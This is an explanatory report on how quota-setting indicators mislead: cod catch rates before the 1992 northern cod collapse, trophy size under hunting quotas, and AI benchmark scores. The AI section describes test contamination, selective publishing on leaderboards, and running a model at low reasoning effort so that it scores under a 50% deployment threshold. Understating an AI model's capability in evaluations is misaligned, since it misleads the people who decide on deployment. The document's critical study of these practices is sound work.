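The winter fishery took place several months before each June measurement, so when the catch rate was high in early 1992, there were between 100,000 and 300,000 tonnes of fish. Even at the upper end, the quantity had fallen by a third since June 1990. The catch rate was also well above that of the 1980s, when the stock as a whole was much larger, and in 3L it was the highest on record.

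The offshore fishery closed in February 1992, and in July the Canadian government stopped all commercial fishing for northern cod in its waters. By then the estimated weight of spawning fish was 22,000 tonnes, down from 1.6 million in 1962.

### How far the quotas relied on catch rates

Critics have blamed the collapse largely on reliance on commercial catch rates (CPUE). Hutchings and Myers (1994), whose paper started much of the argument, called this reliance one of the two main reasons for overfishing between 1977 and 1991. The assessment history that Murphy and Shelton compiled gives a more mixed picture.

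| Assessment | Data that assessors used to calibrate the stock estimate |
|---|---|
| 1978–1979 | Fishing effort of offshore fleets |
| 1980–1981 | Catch rates |
| 1982 | Catch rates and a survey index, tried separately |
| 1983 | Catch rates |
| 1984 | Catch rates and surveys, with the results averaged |
| 1985 | Catch rates, from 1977 onwards only |
| 1986–1987 | Catch rates and surveys, in separate calibrations |
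| 1988 | Both together, with about seven times more weight on the surveys |
| 1989 | Catch rates and surveys, with the results averaged |
| 1990 to January 1992 | Both together |
| May and June 1992 | Surveys |

Assessors relied mainly on catch rates to estimate the stock until 1985, and after that they always used surveys as well. The worst errors from catch rates came in the earlier period. Until 1985, the assessors joined catch rates from the foreign fleets of the 1960s and 1970s to those from the Canadian fleet that replaced them, although the fleets differed in catchability. When they dropped the older figures, their estimate of the stock fell sharply.

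The surveys were also misleading. In 1986 the survey figure was abnormally high, though catch rates barely changed that year, and it inflated the 1987 estimate. In 1991 and 1992, fish born in 1986 and 1987 looked plentiful in the surveys, but they disappeared before they were seven years old. Murphy and Shelton attribute most of the final overestimate to those fish. They accept that high trawler catch rates also contributed, until the index for the whole stock dropped steeply in 1991.

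Murphy and Shelton had an interest in this conclusion because they worked for the department whose assessments were under attack, and Murphy had helped write some of them. But some critics were insiders too, including Myers, who worked at the department's research centre in St. John's. In 1986, an internal working paper by G. H. Winters had already warned that biased catch rates had led assessors to overestimate the stock since the late 1970s. However, his corrected index showed the stock shrinking from 1983 to 1985, when by later estimates it was still growing.

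The two sides also disagree about the shape of the relationship between catch rate and stock size. Hutchings and Myers fitted a power curve with β between 0.4 and 0.5, so an 80% fall in the stock would cut the catch rate by only about half. Murphy and Shelton object that this analysis used raw catch rates, while the assessments had used standardised ones broken down by age. With the standardised data, they found that a straight line fitted well until about 1988, but that the points for 1989 and 1990 lay above it. They interpreted this as a change in q rather than a power curve.

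This disagreement matters to anyone who relies on an indicator. If the curve is stable, a manager who knows that β is 0.45 can work back from the catch rate to the stock. If catchability holds for ten years and then jumps, the manager can't make that correction in time, because the earlier data look fine. If Murphy and Shelton are right, CPUE is less to blame for the 1980s, but its failure at the end was harder to foresee.

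### Moving fish or missing fish

Researchers also disagree about why the cod bunched together in the south. Hutchings and Myers argued that fleets had fished out the north first and then worked their way south, so the fish only appeared to have moved. Rose and colleagues argue that the fish did move. They point out that the northern fish disappeared first, whereas overfishing alone should have removed the southern fish first, because most of the trawling took place there.

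Their most striking evidence comes from blood samples. Cod make a natural antifreeze in winter, and northern fish appear to make more of it. Every year from 1980, researchers caught cod off southeastern Newfoundland in summer, kept them in tanks and measured their antifreeze over the winter. In fish caught in the summer of 1991, the average peak antifreeze level was 73% higher than in any of the previous ten years, although the water was no colder. Cod of a given age in 3L also became about 25% lighter, close to the weight of northern fish. The antifreeze samples were small and neither observation proves a migration, but local overfishing doesn't easily explain either one.

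Rose and colleagues suggest that cold water, the southward retreat of capelin (the cod's main prey) and decades of heavy fishing all contributed to the move. They say the move made the cod easier to catch, but the catastrophic decline would not have happened without fishing.

Myers and Cadigan tested another natural explanation, the assessors' suggestion that surveys suddenly found so few cod because an exceptionally cold winter in 1991 had killed huge numbers of them. The usual statistical model appeared to support this, implying extra deaths equivalent to about 91% of the fish. But that model assumes that the survey's errors for different ages are independent, when in fact a survey that finds too many three-year-olds in some year usually finds too many four-year-olds as well. With a model that allowed for these shared errors, the estimate of extra deaths was much smaller and statistically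 indistinguishable from zero. In nearly all versions of the analysis that allowed for them, fishing was killing more than half of the older cod each year by 1989 and 1990.

When Myers and Cadigan added data from 1993, the model did find a lasting rise in natural deaths after 1991, but they distrusted the result because the catch data were poor and the model fitted badly. Poor breeding seems an unlikely cause too. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman looked at Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993 and detected no drop in the number of young fish that should have replenished the spawning stock. They calculate that they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%.

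Despite their dispute, both camps think that fishing was far too heavy, and both found that the cod became more concentrated. Myers and Cadigan measured this in the surveys with the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, and found that the concentration began well before 1991. They name overfishing as an obvious possible cause. The cause made no difference to someone reading the catch rates at the time, because the density of cod on the fishing grounds stayed high either way.

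### Catches that nobody reported

A quota can corrupt the data it is based on by giving crews a reason to hide fish, but hidden catches lower CPUE, so they can't explain why the cod index stayed high. If the trawler that caught 12 tonnes in 10 hours reports only 9 tonnes, its apparent catch rate falls from 1.2 to 0.9 tonnes an hour. If crews hide a quarter of their catch every year, the index is too low but its trend is correct. If they hide more as the quota tightens, the index falls too fast and the stock looks worse than it is. Unreported hours could explain the high index, because they make the catch rate look higher than it was.

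Unreported catches cause more error in the reconstruction of the stock, because every missing fish lowers C. Myers and Cadigan warn that an unknown amount of misreporting could have caused considerable error, but they do not try to correct for it. In the analysis that included 1993, their model's errors changed sign around 1987, and they suspect a faulty assumption, such as treating the recorded catches as exact. Growing unreported catches would fit that pattern, but so would other faults.

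The fleets beyond the 200-mile limit add to the uncertainty. More than 50 European trawlers fished just outside it from 1990 on, and the foreign catch reported for 1991 was about 51,000 tonnes. Rose and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the true figure. They think this fishing helps explain why cod kept disappearing after Canada stopped its own fleet.

Some of the damage to the data was probably just poor record-keeping. Between 1985 and 1993, only 28% to 69% of records in the Canadian database included hours fished, depending on the year. For boats under 35 feet, the database had no information that could be used to calculate effort before the closure. Assessors tried using catch per purchase slip instead, assuming that each slip represented about a day's fishing. In 1986 the procedure changed so that a landing could be spread over several slips. Catch per slip could then fall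 without any change in the stock, and the assessors soon stopped using it.

### Where catch rates did better and worse

Catch rates from inshore gillnets, which hang in the water and catch fish that swim into them, were a better warning of the decline. In the parts of 3L that Murphy and Shelton examined, these rates fell fairly steadily from the mid-to-late 1980s, along with the stock. A likely reason is that trawlers can follow a school of fish and gillnets can't. The evidence is thin, because effort data existed only for the larger boats, which landed a small part of the inshore catch.

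The same logbooks could show a decline in cod-trap catch rates or no decline, depending on how the rates were calculated. Suppose one crew lands 10 tonnes in a day and another takes ten days to land the same amount. The average of the two crews' daily rates is 5.5 tonnes, but the total catch divided by the total effort is 1.8 tonnes a day. Hutchings and Myers averaged the rates and found a clear decline in the trap fisheries of 3K and 3L. Murphy and Shelton calculated the index both ways, after correcting what they regarded as errors in the data handling. For 3L, the average declined from 1986 to 1990 while the ratio of totals showed no such trend. For 3K, neither method showed a decline.

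*The illusion of plenty* (Erisman and colleagues, 2011) reports a severe case from recreational fishing off southern California. Anglers fished for barred sand bass and kelp bass where the fish gather to spawn, which kept catch rates high and masked the collapse of both stocks. Anglers have reason to fish at these gatherings even without a quota.

### What the quota added

Most of the gap between catch rates and stock size in northern cod would probably have opened without a quota. The fish gathered in a small area, and skippers went where they could catch the most, as they would have done in an unregulated fishery. Targeting schools made the trawlers' index misleading, and it had the same effect on researchers' catch rates. From 1983, Rose and his colleagues used sonar to find schools of cod in the Bonavista corridor and then towed a net through them. Their income didn't depend on the catch,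 yet their catch rates quadrupled in 1990 and stayed high until 1992, much like the trawlers'. The government's autumn survey, which towed at random positions, also found far more cod in the corridor in 1990, but its catch rates returned to their 1980s level the following year.

Regulation changed how the fleet fished, but its effect on the index is harder to establish. In the early 1980s Canada gave each fishing company its own share of the quota, and partly for that reason the assessors in 1992 left out catch rates from before 1983. Murphy and Shelton later saw no strong case for leaving them out. From 1987 another rule spread the trawlers more evenly over the three areas for a few years, which kept some boats in the north when they might have caught more elsewhere. That would have lowered the average catch rate and made the index slightly more accurate.

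The quota mattered more through its effect on the stock. Errors in the index could harm the fish because managers used it to help set the catch limit. If overfishing helped to concentrate the cod, as Myers and Cadigan think possible, then quotas that were too high also helped to make the index worse, and the index in turn supported high quotas. If the cod concentrated mainly because of cold water and the loss of prey, the index would have failed anyway. We can't tell which happened from the northern cod records, because there was no comparable stock without a quota. Managers can at least test a quota rule in a simulation before they apply it to a real stock.

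The assessors had little time to learn from the real catch rates. The relationship between catch rates and the stock began to change in about 1989, and the assessors stopped using catch rates in May 1992, two months before the moratorium.

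## Hunting records: whether trophy quality falls as quotas rise

Trophy hunting has also produced long records of an indicator that managers use to set quotas. Trophy hunters pay to shoot animals, nearly always males, with large horns, antlers or tusks, which are then measured. Managers call the average measurement trophy quality, and many treat a fall in it as a sign that hunters are taking too many animals.

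According to *Trophy Hunting and Sustainability* (Muposhi, Gandiwa and colleagues, 2016), managers usually set quotas based on the number of animals, trophy size, hunting success (how much of the quota hunters fill), age at harvest, the state of the habitat and whether neighbouring areas share the herd. In Zimbabwe, the wildlife authority sets quotas together with landowners, community representatives and hunting companies. The authority had aerial surveys from 2001 and 2014, and Muposhi and colleagues suspect that quotas set between those years were based on experience and personal opinion. When counts are missing, managers depend more on measurements taken from the hunts themselves.

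### Age, size and numbers

A higher quota should remove more of the older males, and because horns and tusks grow with age, the average trophy should then get smaller. In Matetsi, a safari area in northwestern Zimbabwe, an elephant's tusks weighed about 2.5 pounds more for each extra year of age, and age explained 80% of the variation in tusk weight. Age explained only 33% of the variation in horn size for greater kudu and 28% for sable, both large antelopes, and 15% for buffalo. Trophy size is therefore a good guide to age in elephants but a poor one in buffalo. An old buffalo bull with worn horns can score lower than a younger one under the scoring system of Safari Club International, a hunters' organisation.

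Trophy size can also change very little. Suppose that male kudu reach shootable size at age five, that the same number reach that age every year, and that hunters pick among them at random. If 70% survive each year, the average adult male is 7.3 years old. If a higher quota cuts survival to 60%, the average age settles at 6.5 and there are 25% fewer adult males. In Matetsi, a year of age added about 2.15 inches to a kudu's horn score, so the average trophy would shrink by 1.8 inches, or 1.5%. Hunters there shot about 47 kudu a year, so few that chance could move the yearly average by about 1.1 inches. A manager who compared the average trophy from two years could easily miss the loss of a quarter of the adult males.

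### Mixed results

Muposhi and colleagues followed four species in Matetsi. *Trophy quality trends and hunting effort of selected big game* (Muboko, Dube and colleagues, 2020) did the same in Chewore South, a safari area in northern Zimbabwe. *A temporal analysis of trophy quality in South Africa* (von Brandis and Reilly, 2007) looked for trends by species and by province. *An analysis of trophy size trends in popular hunting species in Namibia* (Walters and Hauptfleisch, 2022) used the forms that Namibian law requires after every successful trophy hunt. In North America, a team led by the biologist Kevin Monteith analysed a hunting club's record books, and the Boone and Crockett Club's *Trophy Quantity vs. Quality* (2013) summarises the results.

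| Place and years | Sample | Quota or number taken | Average trophy size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matetsi, 2004–2015 | 807 buffalo, 565 kudu, 369 sable, 258 elephants (from 2005) | Quota fell for buffalo, rose for sable, no clear change for kudu and elephants; number taken fell for all but sable | Fell for elephants; no trend for the others |
| Chewore South, 2009–2012 | 238 trophies from buffalo, elephants, leopards and lions | Quotas totalled 238 animals, and hunters took 223 | Fell for elephants; no trend for the others |
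| South Africa, 1993–2001 | About 9,000 trophies | Not compared with size | Fell for impala, springbok and mountain reedbuck; rose for blesbok |
| Namibia, 2011–2015 | 11,665 entries for buffalo, roan, sable and kudu | Number taken rose for buffalo (50 to 84), roan (19 to 33) and sable (48 to 73), and fell for kudu (2,266 to 1,495) | Fell for kudu; no trend for the others |
| North America, 1950–2008 | Record books with about 22,000 entries in 25 categories | Not compared with size | Fell slightly in 14 categories |

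These results are mixed, and none of the five studies is a good test of what happens when a quota rises. In Matetsi, only the sable quota rose, and hunters did not shoot more sable as a result. In Namibia, hunters shot more buffalo, roan and sable, but trophies stayed about the same size. Five years may have been too short for an effect to appear. Namibia's northeastern buffalo also mix with a herd about eight times as large in Botswana, so Namibian hunting may have little influence on their horn size.

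The tusks of elephants hunted in Matetsi got about a pound lighter each year. Muposhi and colleagues report that the elephants' age at harvest did not change, but their best estimate was a fall of 0.26 years per year, with an error too large to rule out zero. Tusks gain 2.45 pounds per year of age, so a fall of that size would explain more than half of the lost weight. Hunters killing younger elephants therefore remains a plausible explanation.

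The steady averages for other species may also hide a change. Hunters in Matetsi shot older sable over time, which should have raised the average horn score by about 1.7 inches, but the average showed no trend. Either chance hid the gain or sable of a given age had smaller horns than before. *Trophy hunting in Africa* (Crosmary, Loveridge and colleagues, 2013), a longer study of the same area, makes the second explanation more credible. It found that sable horns shortened by 6% between 1974 and 2008, independently of age. Impala horns shortened by 4%, partly because hunters were shooting younger animals. Kudu horns lengthened by 14% while hunting pressure on kudu eased and hunters shot older animals, which fits the expectation that heavier hunting leads to younger trophies with shorter horns. Sable, which hunters valued and pursued most, showed the largest decline.

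The North American declines were small, averaging 1.87% for antlered species and 0.68% for horned ones. Monteith's team thought heavier hunting had probably left fewer old males. One of its members said there was no evidence that the decline mattered biologically. However, record books only include animals above a minimum score, so they contain no information about ordinary ones. Yearly entries rose from 119 in 1950 to 1,508 in 2010, which could be because there were more large animals or because more hunters wanted to be in the book.

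### Heavy and light hunting compared

Comparing places with different hunting pressure gives better evidence than following one place over time. *Changes in horn size of Stone's sheep over four decades correlate with trophy hunting pressure* (Douhard, Festa-Bianchet and colleagues, 2016) compared two large regions of British Columbia over 37 years. In the heavily hunted region, early horn growth fell by 12% and the number of rams that hunters took fell by 45%. Horns there also became shorter for a given thickness at the base, as one would expect if hunters select for length. The lightly hunted region showed no trend in early horn growth or in the number of rams taken.

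The largest comparison covers bighorn sheep in nine American states and Alberta. LaSharr, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Hunting and mountain sheep*, used 24,786 harvest records from 72 hunt areas between 1981 and 2016. They estimated how large a ram's horns were at age seven, adjusted for weather and forage, and looked for a trend in each area. Size at age seven fell in:

- 7 of the 16 areas where any ram with large enough horns was legal and the number of licences was unlimited
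- 3 of the 22 areas with both a minimum horn size and a quota
- 6 of the 34 areas with a quota and no minimum size

LaSharr and colleagues emphasise that horns were stable or growing in about 78% of all areas, and that more than half of the most intensively hunted areas showed no decline. Morrissey, Hubbs and Festa-Bianchet (2021), in *Horn growth appears to decline under intense trophy hunting*, object that a trend too uncertain to distinguish from zero isn't evidence of stability. Anne Hubbs, who works for Alberta's environment department, was an author of both papers. In one of the areas with the most data, plausible trends ranged from a loss of more than 1 cm a decade to a similar gain. Morrissey and colleagues therefore pooled the trends that LaSharr and colleagues had published. In Alberta, where most areas have a minimum horn size and unlimited licences for residents, horn size at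 age seven fell by an average of 0.08 cm a year, and they estimate that it fell in 95% of areas. In the American areas the average fall was 0.02 cm a year, though the true figure could easily be zero.

The objection is right, and the pooled result is the strongest evidence here that heavy, selective hunting goes with smaller horns. But it compares different places, and Alberta may differ from Arizona or Nevada in ways that the weather and forage data miss. Morrissey and colleagues themselves call such trends a weak basis for inferring evolution. The result also supports a narrower claim than the one about rising quotas, because horns shrank most clearly where licences were uncapped and mostly held their size where managers kept the harvest small. Karabatsos, Larter and colleagues (2023), in *Dall's sheep horn growth and harvest management in the Mackenzie Mountains*, report that average horn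 volume was stable for 16 years among 755 rams in northern Canada, where hunting pressure was consistently low.

### Why trophies get smaller

A smaller average trophy can have several causes, and a manager who picks the wrong one may make the problem worse.

If trophies are getting smaller because hunters are shooting younger animals, average horn size should fall but horn size at a given age should not. Checking this requires the age of each animal, which the Namibian analysis lacked. Granados, Soriguer and Festa-Bianchet could reject this explanation for wild goats in southeastern Spain, because the average age of the goats that hunters shot rose by four years over 18 years and their horns still became shorter.

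Hunting can also change what animals inherit. According to Conservation Frontlines' *Trophy Hunting and Artificial Selection for Small Horns in Mountain Ungulates* (2019), inheritance accounts for about 30–40% of the variation in sheep horn size. A ram with fast-growing horns becomes legal to shoot a few years before large horns bring him many mates, so rams with slow-growing horns may leave more offspring. In *Intense selective hunting leads to artificial evolution in horn size* (2016), Pigeon, Festa-Bianchet and colleagues found inherited change over about three or four generations on Ram Mountain in Alberta, where a legal ram had a 40% chance of being shot each year. Showing inherited change takes family trees or genetic data as well as measurements, over a much longer time than most trophy studies cover. Muposhi and colleagues rightly decline to claim any genetic effect from their roughly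 11 years of data.

Of the 18 professional hunters in Chewore South who answered a questionnaire, 13 said that elephants were declining, probably because of poaching. They knew the area well, but they also made their living from legal hunting. Records of poached carcasses and their tusks would test this explanation better than the hunters' opinions do. Poaching would lower the average trophy size if poachers picked out large tuskers, but poisoning whole herds might reduce the number of elephants without changing the average much.

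Drought, poor forage and disease can stunt horns too. Sheep horns record each year's growth, so researchers can compare it with rainfall and vegetation. LaSharr and colleagues initially found 18 declines in horn size at age seven, and weather and forage explained 4 of them. Crowding can also shrink horns, because more animals share the same food, and a manager who responded by cutting the quota would make the crowding worse. Researchers need a count of the herd to distinguish crowding from overhunting, and LaSharr and colleagues had no reliable counts for most of their areas.

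Finally, the hunters' choices may have changed rather than the animals. Trophy records contain only the animals that hunters shot, so they can't show how many smaller or larger ones hunters let go. *How constraints affect the hunter's decision to shoot a deer* (Diekert, Richter and colleagues, 2016) uses Norwegian hunters' records of the red deer they saw as well as those they shot, covering 181,989 decisions from 1999 to 2010. Hunters were more likely to shoot a given deer when less of the season remained, when more hunters took part and when deer were harder to find. Most of them hunted for meat or recreation, though, and people who pay for a trophy may be more patient.

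### When size holds up and the herd does not

Trophy size works as an indicator if it falls because hunters have depleted the herd. It fails when trophies stay the same size as the herd declines, just as hyperstable catch rates stay high while fish stocks fall. Trophy size can hold steady in this way if hunters travel further or search longer to find equally large horns.

The model that Diekert and colleagues use shows how. A hunter who may shoot one animal should hold out for a minimum size, r, at which the expected gain from seeing one more animal equals the cost of finding it. If horns are evenly spread between 80 and 120 cm, this gives

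(120 − r)² / 80 = cost of one more sighting.

Suppose a hunter would accept horns up to 1.25 cm shorter to save a day's hunting. With one sighting a day, the hunter waits for horns of at least 110 cm, which takes about 4 days and yields an average of 115 cm. If half the herd disappears and sightings come every other day, the minimum falls to about 106 cm and the average to 113 cm, and the hunt takes 5.7 days. Trophy size has dropped by less than 2%, while hunting time has risen by about 40%. This result depends on a long season, because on the last day the hunter should take whatever appears.

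Trophy size can also hold steady because animals arrive from elsewhere. In Matetsi, the hunting block between a national park and a block without hunting had the oldest elephants and the heaviest tusks, at an average of 93 pounds compared with 69 in another block. Muposhi and colleagues suspect that it receives animals from its protected neighbours. Managers can also keep the average up, as in parts of central Europe, where hunters shoot young stags with poor antlers so that better ones can mature. Mysterud and Bischof simulated this practice for red deer in *Can compensatory culling offset undesirable evolutionary consequences of trophy hunting?* (2010) and found that it could offset the selective effect of trophy hunting, so large antlers in such a herd would not prove that hunting had been light.

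To classify the records, one needs some evidence about the herd besides trophy size. Most of that evidence is weak.

| Record | Trophy size | Evidence about the herd | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudu, Namibia | Fell | Counts in two regions fell by 16% | Probably working |
| Elephants, Chewore South | Fell | Most hunters reported a decline | Probably working |
| Buffalo, Chewore South | Steady | Reportedly growing | No sign of decoupling |
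| Sable, Namibia | Steady | Counts in the northeast rose from 1,494 to 2,355 | No sign of decoupling |
| Roan, Namibia | Steady nationally, fell in parks | Counts in the northeast fell by a third | National average decoupled |
| Kudu, Matetsi, 2004–2015 | Steady | Hunters took fewer under an unchanged quota | Possible decoupling |
| Sable, Matetsi, 2004–2015 | Steady | Reports of a possible decline in the wider area | Possible decoupling |
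| Bighorn sheep, Alberta | Fell | Apparently stable | Fell without depletion |
| Stone's sheep, heavy hunting | Fell | Hunters took 45% fewer rams | Unclear: slower growth alone could make fewer rams legal |
| All other records above | Mixed | No suitable count | Cannot classify |

The kudu in Namibia fit the expected pattern, but about 97% of the trophies came from private farms, while the counts came from communal land. Rabies was also killing kudu during those years, so the herd may have shrunk for reasons other than hunting. Conservancies, the community organisations that manage wildlife on communal land, still made more kudu available to hunters as the counts fell.

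Roan, another large antelope, are the clearest case of trophy size failing to track population. In Bwabwata National Park and the conservancies of the Zambezi region, the count fell from 1,789 in 2012 to 1,192 in 2015. Walters and Hauptfleisch nonetheless read the steady national trophy size as a sign that hunters were not taking too many roan. Most of the trophies came from private farms, where owners commonly breed roan for large horns. Trophy size fell significantly in the national parks, which produced the largest roan trophies, so the park average was a better warning than the national one. Two counts don't establish a long decline, and roan can move between areas, but the counts should have kept Walters and Hauptfleisch from drawing a reassuring conclusion.

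Bighorn sheep in Alberta show the opposite mismatch. *Decrease in horn size and increase in age of trophy sheep* (Festa-Bianchet, Pelletier and colleagues, 2014) found that horns became smaller between 1974 and 2011 although the population seemed stable. A manager who used horn size to judge the number of sheep would have wrongly inferred a decline, but the measurements were informative about how fast horns grow.

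### What the limits did to the measurements

Much of this is unrelated to quotas, since farmers who breed roan for their horns and buffalo that cross a border would make average trophy size harder to interpret anyway. But a quota can change which animals hunters choose. A hunter who may shoot only one animal has a reason to pass over small ones, which keeps trophies large as the herd shrinks. A hunting company with a fixed quota to fill may instead take young males, as Muposhi and colleagues suspect happened in Matetsi. A quota could therefore hide a decline or exaggerate it, and none of these studies measured which effect was larger.

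A minimum horn size has a more predictable effect, because only animals that meet it enter the data. Morrissey and colleagues give an example in which hunters may take only rams with horns over 100 cm. If the average in the whole population falls from 90 to 80 cm, the average among legal rams falls only from 105.25 to 103.73 cm. The hunting record then shows about 1.5 cm of the 10 cm decline, even if everyone measures honestly. A set of AI test results would have the same defect if it included only models that had passed a threshold.

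The number of legal rams is far more sensitive. With the spread of sizes in that example, the share of rams above 100 cm drops from about 16% to 2%. Alberta's managers had a similar warning when the proportion of trophy rams appeared to fall and, in later years, so did the success of resident hunters.

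## Experiments on AI models: what moves a score without moving ability

Researchers can hold an AI model constant while changing how they measure it, which a biologist can't do with a cod stock. A finished model stays the same from one test to the next, so when researchers change the questions, settings or scoring rules, any consistent difference in the score must come from the test.

### Test questions that leaked

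Most benchmark questions are public, and developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may have seen the questions and answers before the test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmark validity, warns that this is likely even when developers act in good faith. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) compared benchmarks with DCLM-baseline, a large collection of training text, and classed 27.7% of MMLU's entries as contaminated. MMLU is one of the general tests in METR's template.

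Researchers need new questions of the same difficulty to show that having a question in the training data raised a model's score, because finding it there isn't enough. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new counterpart to GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 school maths problems from 2021. People wrote the new problems without AI help, and the team kept 1,205 that matched the old set in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

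Three checks tested whether the new set, GSM1k, was as hard as GSM8k. People who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems, compared with 4.07 GSM8k problems in the same time. Two early models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

Some later models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation. But the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. A leaked answer adds nothing if the model would have got the problem right anyway, so leaks should matter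 most on tests that are hard for the model.

SWE-bench Verified is a harder test, with 500 tasks in which a model must fix real faults in public software projects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised these tasks instead of writing new ones. They reworded the fault reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. A function group called "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They ran the project's own tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the fault was still there and everything else still worked.

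The disguise lowered the scores of four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. Renaming had the largest effect. In a separate check, experts showed each model a task's identifier and a little of the fault report, then looked in its answer for details that could only have come from prior exposure. Every model showed clear signs of such exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it reproduced parts of the actual fix or its tests.

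Models might score lower on disguised code because it is harder to work with. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised tasks created after the models' release. The models solved as many of these tasks as they had without the disguise, but took more steps. This is good evidence that familiarity explains the losses on the older tasks, though the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways. Some of the lost points may also reflect real ability, since familiarity with a popular software project makes a model more useful to the people who work on it.

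In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline with 10 copies or fewer and jumped to nearly perfect at about 100. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them, so a model with practically no mathematical ability could get a nearly perfect score.

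These models had at most 344 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and the team trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies. More training on fresh text also weakened the effect. The experiment shows how large the error can get, but not how large it is in a commercial model.

When a test's answers leak into a model's training data, the model's score tends to rise. On a test of dangerous capability, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may face an unnecessary inquiry. If a high score can restrict deployment, the developer has a reason to remove the test questions from its training data, which would make the score more accurate. On a test that a model passes by scoring high, such as one that counts correct refusals, a leak could instead hide a real problem. Leaks also occur when no deployment limit depends on the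 score, so such limits don't cause most of this inaccuracy.

Some evidence suggests that old tests can still rank models well. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) describes experiments with image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on freshly collected images, but the new scores were strongly related to the old ones. A correct ranking is enough for a leaderboard, but a deployment limit set at 50% also requires the scores themselves to be accurate.

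### Choosing which result to publish

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site then gives each model i a strength π<sub>i</sub> so that the chance of i beating j is

π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)

and converts these strengths to points. On the usual scale, a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the votes.

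*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they tested. To see how much developers could gain from this, the researchers submitted the same model twice without telling the site's operators. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

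LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 17-point gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their error ranges overlapped. It was right about the noise, but a developer who may publish the higher of two scores benefits from noise. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% ranges, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points above its true level on average, and the best of 27 would score a little over 20 points above it.

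Singh and colleagues also simulated much larger gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena rightly objected that the result depends on the spread of scores, which the team had chosen arbitrarily. When versions really differ, part of the gain is real because the developer has found its best model. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new users voted on the released model. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to label scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

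A score in a company's safety file is not updated by new votes. If a developer reports the lowest of several runs, as in the earlier example of a model with a true ability of 52, the error remains unless someone repeats the test.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many unpublished versions of a model a developer could have tried before its published lead lost statistical support. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so in their scenarios 27 attempts gave only as many chances of a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also checked 394 claims on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, that one model was better than the one ranked just below it. For 391 of them, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance even if the developer had tried only one version. One of the other three, a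 third-place model's lead over fourth place, would lose its support if the developer had tried three or more versions.

Developers whose models appear in the Arena can collect the prompts that its users type. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of the final training data came from the Arena. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts.

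| Share of Arena data | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. The model may still have become better at answering the kind of question Arena users ask, an improvement that MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions would hardly detect. LMArena also points out that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human voters. But, as Goodhart's law suggests, a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts.

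### How hard the testers try

Small technical settings can make a model look less capable than it is. When Zhang and colleagues ran their maths tests, the standard software cut answers off after 256 tokens (pieces of words), before some models had finished reasoning, so the researchers raised the maximum to 1,000.

A model's score also depends on how much computation it uses. Many recent models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 at low and high effort on five groups of tasks. The model scored at least 5.5 percentage points higher at high effort, whichever group the researchers left out of the calculation. In the same study, GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, by 5.3 points over 552 tasks. Changing one setting therefore affected the score about as much as switching to a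 newer model.

Better questions can have a larger effect. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) claims in its subtitle to double performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. One model rewrote the questions using background material that did not contain the answers, and other models answered the rewritten versions. The exam was newer than the training data of every model in the study, so the models can't have memorised it from that data. Whether this counts as elicitation is debatable, since the background material contributes to the improvement. It probably should count in a safety test, because someone who wants to misuse a model can also look up background material.

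Suppose a limit applies at 50% and a model scores 53% at high effort. If running it at low effort lowers its score by 5.5 points, it scores 47.5% and avoids the limit. A malicious user could still switch to high effort after release, so testing at low effort only makes the model look safer.

A report that the model scored 47.5% at the low setting would be true, so people would discover the problem only by rerunning the test at a higher effort setting.

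### Whether the model recognises the test

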